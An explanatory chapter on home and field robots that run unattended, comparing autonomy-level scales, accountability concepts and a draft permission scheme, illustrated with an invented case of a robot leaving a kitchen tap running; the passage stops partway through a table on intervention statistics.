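# Robots that act while their owner is away: levels of automation and accountability

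## Robots that work while nobody is there

Robots now do a good deal of scheduled work with nobody standing by. Robot vacuum cleaners sweep flats while the household is out. Mowers cut lawns, farm robots weed between rows, delivery robots carry parcels along pavements, and inspection robots walk through industrial plants reading gauges. Their owners give instructions beforehand and see the results afterwards. An *unattended run* is a period of scheduled robot work during which nobody responsible for the robot is present.

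The person who starts an ordinary power tool also watches for problems and switches it off if something goes wrong. When a robot runs unattended, some of these jobs pass to software, some to a person watching remotely, and some to nobody. The consequences depend on what the robot can touch. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under a sofa stops and leaves the carpet dirty, but a robot with hands can open a tap or switch on a hob and leave it on when it moves to another task.

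### Delegated schedules

The clearest household example is NEO, a humanoid robot that 1X launched in October 2025 with a feature called Chores. In the company's announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (2025), Jang, Sleeper and Børnich write that owners can give the robot a list of tasks, set a time and "come back to a cleaner space every day". Such a list is a *delegated schedule*, a set of instructions given in advance for what a robot should do and when, which it can follow without needing approval each time.

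Several other features make it practical for the owner to leave. 1X's order page, *NEO*, lists a phone app for scheduling chores and monitoring the robot. NEO runs for four hours and plugs itself in when its battery runs low. For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner can book a 1X Expert, a person who guides it remotely at an agreed time. The owner can also pilot it from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality headset. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that parts of the home can be "no go" zones, which the robot never enters.

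An owner who approves a chore in advance never knows all the conditions under which the robot will do it. When approving a Wednesday chore on Sunday, for example, the owner does not know what will be in the sink or which version of its software the robot will be running.

Robot mowers work within tighter bounds. In *Roborock RockNeo Q110H Review*, Davis (2026) tested a $1,300 mower for a week. Setup took about 45 minutes, part of which Davis spent walking behind the mower and steering it around the edge of each section of the yard. After that, the mower planned its own stripes. Davis had to rescue it several times from a sandy pit near its dock. With nobody home, it would have stayed there until someone came back, leaving the lawn unmown.

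An inspection robot usually repeats a route that a technician has taught it, on a site where the operator controls who comes in and staff can follow up an odd reading. A home has no control room, and the positions of its contents change from day to day.

### What home robots did alone in late 2026

Most of what is known about what home humanoids can do on their own comes from their makers. 1X promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night, and its order page offered early owners "basic autonomy". Notebookcheck's *1X NEO* reported that the company planned to reach its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that 1X had still not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

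Reporters outside the company have been more skeptical. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reports that the robot did none of its tasks autonomously in a 2025 Wall Street Journal test. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described hands with touch sensing and force control, but judged that the robot still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Little had changed by 10 November 2026, when Dolejš (2026), in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, reported that NEO could do only basic housework alone and that a person guided it through everything else, by arrangement with the owner.

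In San Francisco, the startup Tau Robotics sends humanoid cleaners to people's homes. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the experience of an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked the service. Human pilots steered the robots remotely. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. The second visit went more smoothly, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

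Tau's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl told the reporter that the robot could already vacuum and mop without human help. In August, another cofounder, Alexander Koch, had said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum" and that humans mostly directed that. These statements seem to conflict, but the robot may have improved in the three months between them, or both may be true if it can push a vacuum cleaner around a room once a person has picked the room.

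In China, too, people stay close to the machine. AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) followed a robot that customers in Beijing and Shenzhen can hire for three hours at 149 yuan ($22). An engineer helped it into the flat, and it worked beside a human cleaner, who said it had reduced her workload "a bit". *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported that in a model apartment in Wuhan, the SeeLight S1 robot took bread from a counter, heated chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes. It also reported that 100 of the robots had entered household testing, but a day later People's Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) said that what appears to be the same trial would start in the third quarter of the year.

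Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its humanoid, Optimus, until late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Predictions for the field vary widely. Koch expects Tau to phase out its human technicians around 2028 or 2029. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that effective home cleaning would take another decade.

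Robots in empty homes therefore do little more than vacuum, mop, fetch things and switch off lights, and most of the evidence that they do even this comes from their makers. The reporter in San Francisco watched the robot work, and the Chinese cleaner was in the flat with her robot, so neither case was as hard a test as a list of chores in an empty home.

### Not watching, not on site, not reachable

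People use "away" loosely, and the differences matter once something goes wrong.

Someone who is *not watching* may be in the next room with the door shut, where they can still hear water running and reach the sink in ten seconds. Someone who is *not on site* cannot turn off the tap by hand, but may be able to see the kitchen through the robot's cameras and take over its arms. Someone who is *not reachable* does not get a message in time to act on it, perhaps because they are on a flight, their phone is silenced or their connection is down.

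Being on site and watching the robot do not always go together. A parent asleep upstairs is on site but is not watching and may not wake for an alert. An owner at the office can watch the robot by phone. Tau's technicians also work from elsewhere, wearing virtual-reality goggles to watch closely through the robot's cameras, but they can suddenly lose contact with it. Newsroom America reported that Weinzierl attributed the stalls on that first San Francisco visit to heat, which had shut down the on-duty pilot's equipment and left the pilot unable to reach the robot.

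A run is unattended, as the term is used here, if nobody responsible is on site, even if someone is watching remotely. The options for handling a mishap depend on who is nearby, watching or reachable. An alert may be enough for an owner in the next room. An owner across town needs remote control of the robot, or a neighbour with a key. If nobody is reachable, the outcome depends on the robot's *fallback*, meaning what it does when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping, withdrawing or calling a person.

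### The people involved

The *owner* is the person or organisation that has the robot and sets its tasks, whether or not they operate it. A household that rents a NEO for $499 a month counts as its owner, regardless of who holds legal title. A Tau customer is not an owner, because Tau brings the robot, directs it and takes it away.

A *supervisor* watches a robot from a distance, continuously or from time to time, and can intervene. A *remote operator* steers or guides the robot from another place and often works for its maker. One person can switch from supervisor to operator within a minute. Tau's technicians, for example, oversee the software that controls the robot and step in when it gets stuck. A NEO owner who pilots the robot with a headset is its remote operator during that session.

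The *maker* designs and sells the robot, and often keeps changing it after the sale. In January 2026, 1X announced a software update that would let NEO attempt tasks involving objects and surroundings it had never encountered (1X, 2026). An owner may therefore write a schedule for a robot that, some weeks later, behaves differently while working through it.

A *bystander* is anyone the robot can affect who has no part in running it, such as a guest, a child, or a courier at the door. Goldberg warned CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall, and may thrash about and hit someone while getting up. Bystanders can also be in another room or even another home.

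When one of these people is harmed, "who is responsible?" can mean several things. *Accountability* is the duty to explain an action to someone entitled to ask, and to face the consequences. Someone has *moral responsibility* for an outcome if it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. *Liability* is a legal duty to compensate for harm, with or without fault.

In everyday life, people generally distinguish between being liable, being to blame and having to answer for something. In many places a dog's owner must pay for a bite even after taking all reasonable care, and so is liable without being to blame. A friend who forgets to pass on a warning may deserve blame even though no court would order a payment. The head of a hospital department may have to answer to the board for a colleague's mistake.

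Liability for a home robot may also fall on someone without insurance. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) reports that the historian Emily Kate Genatowski lived for a year with a humanoid robot that broke the crockery and that no company would insure.

### An invented case: the running tap

The following case is invented and serves as the running example from here on. An owner who lives in an upstairs flat goes out on weekdays and has a home robot that waters the plants.

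| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday | The owner schedules the robot to water the plants at 10:00 each weekday. |
| Tuesday night | A software update changes how the robot retries failed steps. |
| Wednesday, 10:07 | The robot opens the kitchen tap to fill the watering can. |
| 10:08 | The can slips and blocks the drain. The robot marks the step as failed and starts the next chore with the tap running. |
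| 10:09 | The robot's software sends the owner an alert. |
| By 11:00 | Water has damaged the flat below. |
| 12:30 | The owner reads the alert. |

A remote operator was available all this time, and neither the robot nor any person called one.

The alert went out within two minutes of the tap opening, when at least some of the harm could still have been prevented. The owner read it two hours and 21 minutes later. At six litres a minute, a modest flow for a kitchen tap, more than 300 litres would have run between 10:08 and 11:00. The owner was off site and effectively unreachable, but the remote operator, who was also off site, could be reached and could perhaps have used the robot's hand to close the tap.

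This sequence could happen without a major malfunction. The robot correctly marked the watering step as failed, since the can was not full and the plants were dry. But it left the tap it had opened running, which was now the more urgent problem. Wednesday's run was also the first on the new software, and it is unclear whether the old version would have tried again or shut off the water.

The case goes slightly beyond what reporters have seen home robots do alone. Merritt lists watering plants among NEO's chores. 1X rates NEO's hands as submersible and its body as splash-proof, so the company evidently expects it to work around water. Tau's robot left taps dripping while a human pilot was controlling it.

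It is unclear how much the robot was deciding for itself when it went on to the next chore, or whether the permission the owner gave on Sunday still held for software that arrived on Tuesday night. Perhaps the robot should have ended the run or called the operator at once when a step failed with water running. Finding out what it sensed at 10:08 will depend on what it recorded and who may read the record. Blame might fall on the owner who did not look at a phone all morning, on the engineers who changed the retry rule, on whoever decided when the robot should call for help, or on no one. The neighbour downstairs, who agreed to none of this, has a wet ceiling and needs to know who should pay for the repair.

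## Scales that grade how much a machine decides

A washing machine runs unattended for an hour but decides almost nothing, because it follows a fixed programme. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes such machines as automated, and reserves "autonomous" for systems that can work out several courses of action and choose one. Home robots fall between the two, in a range that engineers have been dividing into levels since the 1970s.

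An *autonomy level* is a grade on a scale of how far a machine senses, decides and acts without a person. Many such scales exist, and the same number can mean different things on different scales. The oldest scale in common use ranks ways of sharing a decision, and a computer at level 4 makes a suggestion and waits. The scale for cars ranks how much of the driving is left to a person, and a vehicle at level 4 drives itself with nobody ready to take the wheel.

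### Who chooses, and who hears about it

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles, and especially their arms and sensors, from a distance. It ranked the ways a person on the surface can share the work with a computer on a scale from one to ten. The table paraphrases a later version of the scale from the American Bureau of Shipping, which the National Academies reprint.

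| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
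| 10 | Decides everything, acts, and ignores the person |

Up to level 5, nothing happens until the person agrees. From level 7, the computer acts without needing the person's agreement, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about the action.

The levels are ranked as if the owner is paying attention. If the owner is on a flight, a level 5 robot does nothing and the plants stay dry, while a level 6 robot waits for the veto period to run out and then acts, as it would at level 7. The owner of a level 6 robot may believe that they have kept a veto, but they can use it only while they are reading their messages.

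### A level for each stage of the work

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with four, one for each stage of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic.

An inspection robot, for example, might read every gauge on its route unaided and pick out the readings that look odd, but leave a technician to decide whether to shut a valve and then shut it. Its level of automation would be high for acquiring information, fairly high for analyzing it, and close to zero for deciding and acting.

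Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. A designer first considers how a proposed mix of levels would affect the people who work with the system, since automation changes their work as well as replacing parts of it. For example, a technician who used to read gauges now reads a list of exceptions, and may become worse at recognizing a normal reading. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

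Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, has a scale that shows the stages side by side. At both degree A2 and degree A3, the ship's system gathers information, analyses it and starts actions. At A2, a person holds the authority to decide, and the system must wait for their confirmation. At A3, the system doesn't wait for confirmation, but it always informs the person.

Separating the stages also helps to locate a failure. When the tap was running at 10:08 on Wednesday, the robot may have failed to sense that water was still flowing, sensed it but failed to connect it with a blocked drain, or made that connection but still ranked the next chore higher. Better sensors would fix only the first fault, and a single overall grade would be the same for all three.

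### Who senses, plans and acts

Undersea vehicles and ships have trained crews, but a home robot works for people with little or no training. *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a 2012 report by Beer, Fisk and Rogers that led to a journal article in 2014, focuses on service robots in homes and workplaces. It starts from the usual description of a robot as a machine that senses, plans and acts, and sets out ten ways to divide those three activities between robot and person.

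| Level | Name | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual | The person does everything |
| 2 | Teleoperation | The person senses and plans, and the robot helps with actions such as gripping |
| 3 | Assisted teleoperation | The person steers, and the robot steps in, for instance to avoid a collision |
| 4 | Batch processing | The person sets the goal and the plan, and the robot carries them out |
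| 5 | Decision support | Both make plans, the person picks one, and the robot carries it out |
| 6 | Shared control, human initiative | The robot does the task, and the person watches and may step in |
| 7 | Shared control, robot initiative | The robot does the task and asks for help when it has difficulty |
| 8 | Executive control | The person gives a broad goal, and the robot does the rest |
| 9 | Supervisory control | The robot does everything, and the person watches continuously and can override it |
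| 10 | Full autonomy | The robot does everything, with no person involved |

At level 6 a person has to notice the trouble, while at level 7 the robot has to. This difference is important for anyone who leaves the house, because someone who is not watching cannot notice it.

The order of the top levels is less helpful, because a higher level can come with closer supervision. Someone watches a level 9 robot the whole time, while a level 8 robot may have nobody watching it. The order makes sense as a ranking of how much planning the robot does, but an owner could easily read it as a ranking of how safely the robot can be left alone.

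Beer and colleagues argued that designers should ask what a robot should do, and to what extent, not merely what it can do. To choose a level, the designer first considers the task and the surroundings, then decides which parts of the task the robot should take on and checks how well it can sense, plan and act for each part. The designer uses the answers to place the robot on the ten-level scale, then tests that choice against its likely effects on people, such as whether they will trust the robot too much or lose track of what it is doing, and against the robot's reliability and how critical the task is.

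A designer who applied this procedure to watering plants in an upstairs flat could assign different levels to different parts of the chore. Carrying a can from room to room could sit at level 8, because a spill would wet only the owner's floor. Filling the can is more critical, because a tap left open can damage someone else's home. If the robot cannot reliably tell whether a drain is clear, filling belongs at level 7 or lower, with a person who answers when the robot asks for help.

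### Who must take over

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with other government and industry experts on the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. Its 2008 edition, as quoted by the National Academies, has four modes. Under *remote control*, a person steers continuously while looking directly at the machine. Under *teleoperation*, the person relies on the machine's sensors and either moves its parts or gives it one small goal after another. A *semi-autonomous* machine works alone between exchanges with a person. A *fully autonomous* machine completes its mission "within a defined scope" without human intervention while adapting to conditions.

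NEO is teleoperated when its owner pilots it, and semi-autonomous when it needs a person only for unfamiliar chores. The wider ALFUS framework also rates how difficult the mission and surroundings are, since crossing an empty car park unaided is easier than crossing a busy kitchen.

The best-known scale is J3016, from the engineering society SAE International. *SAE defines six levels of driving automation* (Smith, 2014) describes it as a 12-page report from a committee on which Smith served. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) reproduces the chart from the April 2021 edition, which is organised around what the person in the driver's seat has to do.

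| Level | Name | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | All the driving |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driving, with help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial automation | Watching constantly while the car steers, accelerates and brakes |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Taking over when the car requests it |
| 4 | High automation | Nothing, as long as the car stays within its limits |
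| 5 | Full automation | Nothing, anywhere |

The boundaries between levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most. A level 2 car depends on the driver to notice a problem, while a level 3 car must detect the problem itself and alert the driver to take over. A level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds or nobody is in it.

### Operating limits

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where and when the car can drive. J3016 uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions a driving system is designed to handle, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A level 4 shuttle might run along a single road at walking pace. It would outrank a level 2 car that crosses a continent with an attentive driver, though few people would call the shuttle more capable.

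*Operating limits*, in the broader sense needed for robots, are the tasks a robot may do and the places, times and conditions in which it may do them. The maker sets the outer limits by designing and testing the robot for certain uses. The owner can narrow them, for instance by marking the nursery as a no-go zone or allowing the robot to use the tap only when an adult is home.

A level of automation means little unless the robot's task and surroundings are also specified. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) gives the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example of a robot that can clean its assigned area without human intervention, which earns it the top grade for independence from an operator. The Roomba can do this because it only has to deal with floors and dust. If it had an arm and had to clear the table first, the same grade would be far harder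 to earn.

A robot also has to tell when it is about to leave its limits. This is easy for places and times, because the robot has a map and a clock, but harder for conditions. According to the SAE chart, level 3 and level 4 features will not operate unless all the required conditions are met. A home robot could apply the same rule by checking that the drain is clear before it starts to fill a can, but it would also need to keep checking while the water runs. In the invented case, the drain was clear at 10:07 and the can blocked it a minute later, so a check at the start would have passed.

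### How long before someone has to step in

In the magazine No-Till Farmer, Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell proposed a scale that grades farm robots by how much time a person has to spend attending to them while they work, regardless of the technology inside. *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*, by Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, gives a compact version with a nickname for each level.

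| Level | Where the person is | Time between interventions | Nickname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steering the robot | None | |
| 1 | Within sight of the robot | About 5 minutes | Hands off |
| 2 | In the field or nearby | About 1 hour | Eyes off |
| 3 | Overseeing many robots | Up to 8 hours | Mind off |
| 4 | Not on site | Up to 3 days | Monitoring off |
| 5 | Not on site | More than 3 days | Development off |

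The researchers' example of level 1 is a tractor that follows a satellite signal. At level 3, a person may still have to swap batteries or rescue a stranded robot. Level 4 requires better software on the robot, base stations in the field where robots can change batteries and get minor repairs, and usually a reliable connection to people elsewhere. At level 5, the robots learn from their own experience and from one another.

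This scale is the most practical one for an owner deciding whether to go out. Someone who leaves for nine hours wants a robot that rarely needs help more than once in that time, and can check the robot's number on the scale against that need. Makers could measure the number by counting how often people had to step in.

The scale has a serious gap, because it measures how often a robot needs help but not how quickly the help must come. A stuck mower can wait until evening, while a robot that has left a tap running needs someone within minutes, yet both could have the same average time between interventions.

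### What role is left for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is about software that carries out tasks on a computer, but its scale transfers easily to robots. The paper defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names each of five levels after the user's remaining role.

As an *operator*, the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives the agent advice and preferences but cannot take over. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck or before it does something consequential. An *observer* can only read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

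To show that these levels are design choices, Feng and colleagues imagined an agent with the same model, tools and request at every level. The user wants help understanding the economic effects of generative AI in the United States. When the user is a consultant, the agent asks what the report should look like. When the user is an approver, it picks a format and asks for a yes or no. When the user is an observer, it delivers the report without asking. The agent is equally capable at each level, and its developer decides how often it asks.

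They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends on the range of actions an agent can take. Software that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day. By this measure, a humanoid with hands has far more agency than a robot vacuum cleaner, even if both can work alone for the same length of time.

The approver's role seems to suit an owner who is out, but it depends on the robot recognising which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with users who approve requests without reading them. Few people would have put "turn on the kitchen tap" on a list of actions needing approval, because it is usually harmless.

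Their method for measuring a level also has weaknesses. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, and rates it at the observer level if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on, until the agent passes. How much help an agent needs is a measure of its capability, which they had argued should be treated separately from autonomy. The threshold also counts all failures equally, however serious they are. A robot that waters the plants properly on 19 weekdays out of 20 would meet a 95% threshold even if it flooded the flat below on the twentieth.

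### Grading the running tap

Three of these scales give different answers for the robot that left the tap running.

| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 of 10 | The robot went on to its next chore, and its software then alerted the owner |
| SAE, by analogy | 4 as the owner used it, 2 as it performed | Nobody was standing by, but the robot neither made the kitchen safe nor asked an available person to take over |
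| Field robots | 4 by the owner's whereabouts, 1 by time | Nobody was on site, but the robot needed help eight minutes into the run |

Each grade is open to argument. If the software sends alerts only when it classes a step as failed, the robot arguably belongs at 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the owner hears only what the software selects. Eight minutes on one bad morning is weak evidence of the average time between interventions. The owner was not standing by to receive the alert, which counts against level 3 on the SAE pattern, although someone might assign that level because the robot sent one.

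The scales disagree more clearly if the robot prevents the flood. Suppose it had closed the tap at 10:08, gone on to its next chore and then alerted the owner. It would rise from 2 to 4 on the SAE pattern, because it made the situation safe without help, and on the field-robot scale it would have got through the morning without an intervention. It would still get a 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it acted first and informed the owner afterwards. That scale measures decision-making most directly, but at least in this case, its rating is the same whether or not the floor floods.

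In SAE terms, the robot was like a level 2 car and needed someone watching it. Its owner made the mistake of going out as if it were at level 4.

### One robot, several levels

The most common criticism of autonomy levels is that a real machine rarely has just one. NEO's level changes with the chore, and can change within a chore when a remote operator takes over. Under the British code of practice for autonomous ships, which grades vessels from 0 to 5, different functions aboard one ship may be at different levels. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping regulator, recognizes that a ship may operate at several of its four degrees of autonomy during a single voyage.

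Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator on how crews use cockpit automation. Several airlines had first defined a strict hierarchy of automation levels in their policies. They found that pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system on and off independently, in combinations that do not fit such a hierarchy, so they rewrote the policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

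van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, tried mixing levels on purpose. They took an eight-level NASA scale that divides each decision into observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and designed control screens for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. On one screen, the system proposed tasks and a person chose among them. On another, the system acted on goals it had received, and the person could intervene only afterwards. Two naval experts worked through a scenario of rising urgency and did not consistently prefer either. Two more then assessed a mixed version, in which the system did most of the observing and interpreting by itself but needed a person's approval for safety-critical actions. They preferred different levels for different stages.

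Four experts are very few, and the mixed design is still a concept. Van Tuijn and colleagues also list its drawbacks, including that operators may lose track of who is in control. Its task locks would still suit a home robot well. Before a mission, the user can lock certain critical tasks so that they always need human approval, and nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. However, the general design for human approval also lets the system act once a visible countdown has expired, which is a weakness in an empty flat, where nobody sees the countdown.

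Kim and colleagues object more fundamentally that a single scale from "human" to "machine" leaves things out wherever a robot is placed on it. They reviewed 500 research papers on human-robot interaction that mentioned autonomy. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Of the 235 that stated or implied a definition, 178 meant the robot's independence from an operator while it was running, and only 18 meant how much people had decided before it started.

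An absent owner's involvement falls almost entirely in the part these scales neglect, the setup before the run. The owner chooses chores, sets times and marks no-go zones on Sunday, then has no involvement once the run starts at 10:00 on Wednesday. A robot with a detailed schedule and a robot told vaguely to look after the flat would get the same grade for independence during the run, even though the owner has decided far more for the first robot.

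One remedy is to grade each function, stage and phase separately. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that as the grades multiply, they become a description of one particular system and lose the generality that made a scale attractive. That loss may be acceptable for a household robot. Its owner needs to know that this robot can be left alone with a vacuum cleaner but not with a tap, and doesn't need a theory that covers every robot.

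### Whether levels predict how people perform

Psychologists and engineers who study how people work with machines hoped the scales could also be used to predict automation's effects on operators' performance, workload and awareness. If those effects were regular at each level, designers could look up the right level in a table. David Kaber, a leading researcher on levels of automation, reviewed this research programme in a position paper, and Jamieson and Skraaning wrote a response subtitled *Why we might consider throwing the baby out with the bathwater*.

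The two sides agree on much. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, Kaber accepts that individual experiments conflict and that researchers have relied too much on artificial tasks. Kaber would still keep the levels because designers find them handy and have nothing better. He would also divide them more finely to make their predictions more accurate, and he cites SAE's adoption of levels as a sign that they are useful.

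Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined the strongest evidence for prediction, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues. Only four of the experiments used participants other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators and, for each of the five, calculated the rank correlation between the level of automation and performance on the main task. This is 1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent trend. The correlation was 0 in three of the studies, 1 in a study of airline pilots, and −0.82 in a study of military personnel routing drones.

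The five results give weak support to any rule, but they do not prove that the level of automation has no effect. The method counts only statistically significant differences, and because professionals are scarce, experiments with them may be too small to detect a modest one. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the ranking method, which they took from the meta-analysis. In their own experiment, the operators' awareness of the situation varied strongly with the level of automation. The comparison does show that patterns found among students after a few hours' training cannot be assumed to hold in a control room.

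They respond to Kaber's argument that nobody has a replacement for the levels by saying that a lack of alternatives does not make a poor model good. They also report that at a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked the engineers whether any of them found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

The dispute matters for home robots mainly because of the people who supervise them. A remote operator could perform better or worse at level 6 than at level 7, particularly when they have to understand an unfamiliar kitchen within seconds of taking over, whereas an owner who is out is not performing a task. A maker that wants to know how many robots one operator can handle should test operators with robots in real homes, because it cannot work out the number from a scale.

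### What a level leaves unsaid about duties

Suppose two households use the same model of robot, with the same software, for the same chores. One pays for a service whose staff watch the robot and step in when needed, while the other relies on alerts to the owner's phone. During an uneventful run, both robots have the same level on most of these scales, but if a tap is left running, different people should have to explain why nobody turned it off.

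A level describes how work is divided between a person and a machine, but not who agreed to do the human share, whether they were able to, or who should answer for it if they did not. Van Tuijn and colleagues suggest that labelling each level by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop makes accountability clearer. The labels do show who could have intervened, but that is not enough to assign blame. The remote operator in the tap case could have intervened, yet it would be odd to blame them when nobody called them.

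The argument for levels is that they name which tasks fall to the person and which to the machine, so duties can be assigned to match. Baker and Phillips knew that autonomy is a continuous scale, but they drew up six levels for spacecraft because they wanted something simple enough to use with lawmakers and the public. No-Till Farmer credits the SAE levels with giving policy a framework, and traffic laws in several places now build on them. For example, if everyone understands that a level 3 car may prompt its driver to take over, a legislature can require the driver to stay ready and the maker to give enough warning.

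This works only if the category matches the risk. Jamieson and Skraaning note that J3016 leaves out automatic emergency braking and similar systems, even though they control the car's motion. However, the popular summary that the National Academies reprint gives emergency braking as an example of level 1. A rule that applied "from level 1 upwards" would therefore cover different cars depending on which document its drafters used.

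Even at level 0 of the spacecraft scale, where people on the ground command everything, Baker and Phillips expect a spacecraft to switch itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong, since its controllers may be out of contact. They treat this as a basic requirement for a controllable spacecraft. A rule for robots in empty homes could likewise require any robot that opens a tap to be able to close it again, whatever its level.

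## Authorising a scheduled run

In the tap case, the owner scheduled the watering on Sunday because the robot could do it. Nobody had separately considered whether the robot should do it in that kitchen while the home was empty.

A *permission* is an authorisation for one robot to do one kind of task at one site under stated conditions. Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States, has drafted Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA), a scheme for granting these permissions. In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) present LEA as the last of three checks. The first tests the AI model that controls the robot, the second tests the complete robot, and LEA determines what that robot may do in a particular place. Eide and Holt work on these schemes for Wybe Labs, so they are promoting the company's product. No standards body or regulator has adopted LEA, and comments on the draft closed on 30 November 2026.

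They argue that makers, investors and hospitals confuse capability with permission. Their example is a care home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot may be able to fetch and hand over the insulin, but it should decline, call the nursing staff and record the exchange, because it is not authorised to give medication.

Eide and Holt describe capability as fixed and permission as dependent on the setting. The distinction is useful, but capability depends on the setting too. A robot that can fill a can at a deep sink with a lever tap may fail at a shallow one with a stiff knob. Someone who grants a permission therefore has to ask both whether the robot should do the task and whether it can do it in that particular place.

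### One robot, one task, one site

An LEA permission covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site. The same robot can have several permissions, so it might be allowed to work alone in a warehouse but only under supervision in a care home. Each permission also states an autonomy level, a contact class, an environment class, a learning mode and a status.

The autonomy levels start at A0, where a person steers the robot remotely. A1 is assisted execution, A2 is supervised work on a task, A3 is conditional autonomy and A4 is limited high autonomy. A5 would remove all supervision and limits. Eide and Holt give no way to qualify for A5, because they think no available evidence could justify it.

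The contact class describes the closest contact with people that the task requires, and the learning mode describes how the robot's behaviour can change after approval. Both can cap the autonomy level.

| Class or mode | Meaning | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | No contact with people | No cap from contact |
| C1 | Working near people and interacting with them | No cap from contact |
| C2 | Physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
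| C3 | Clinical and bodily care | A1 |
| LM0 | Software frozen | A4 |
| LM1 | Tested updates only | A4 |
| LM2 | Learning on site | A3 |
| LM3 | Learning from a whole fleet of robots | A2, unless each site controls the changes |

Watering plants in an empty flat would be C0, the most lenient contact class, even though a spill could leak through to the neighbour downstairs. A permission for household chores would therefore also need a class for harm that spreads without contact with the robot, such as flooding or fire.

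The learning mode would have mattered more on Wednesday, after Tuesday's update. If the maker had tested the update as a numbered release before sending it out, the robot would be in LM1 and could work at up to A4. If the robot was instead learning continuously from other households, it would be in LM3 and would need supervision unless the owner's site controlled the changes. Without that control, the schedule would have broken the terms of its permission.

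### Four hundred hours

A new permission is provisional. It becomes earned after the robot has worked under supervision for long enough with a good enough record. Eide and Holt illustrate this with a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts at A2, and to reach A3 it must meet four conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that class of task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
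- at least 98% "fallback integrity", a measure of how reliably it follows the prescribed steps when something goes wrong
- no unresolved incident involving a near miss, an injury or worse

A rate of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours comes to one intervention over 400 hours, so a robot would pass if it needed help once but fail if it needed help twice.

Such small counts give only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. Suppose that interventions occur at random at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). If there are none, the 95% upper bound on *r* is the rate at which this chance is 5%, which is about 3/*T*. For 400 hours, the bound is 0.0075 per hour, or 0.75 per 100 hours, so even a record with no interventions would be compatible with a rate three times the limit. To bring the bound down to 0.25 per 100 hours, the robot would have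 to work for about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

The same assumption gives the chance that robots of different quality would pass this condition.

| True interventions per 100 hours | Expected in 400 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 74% |
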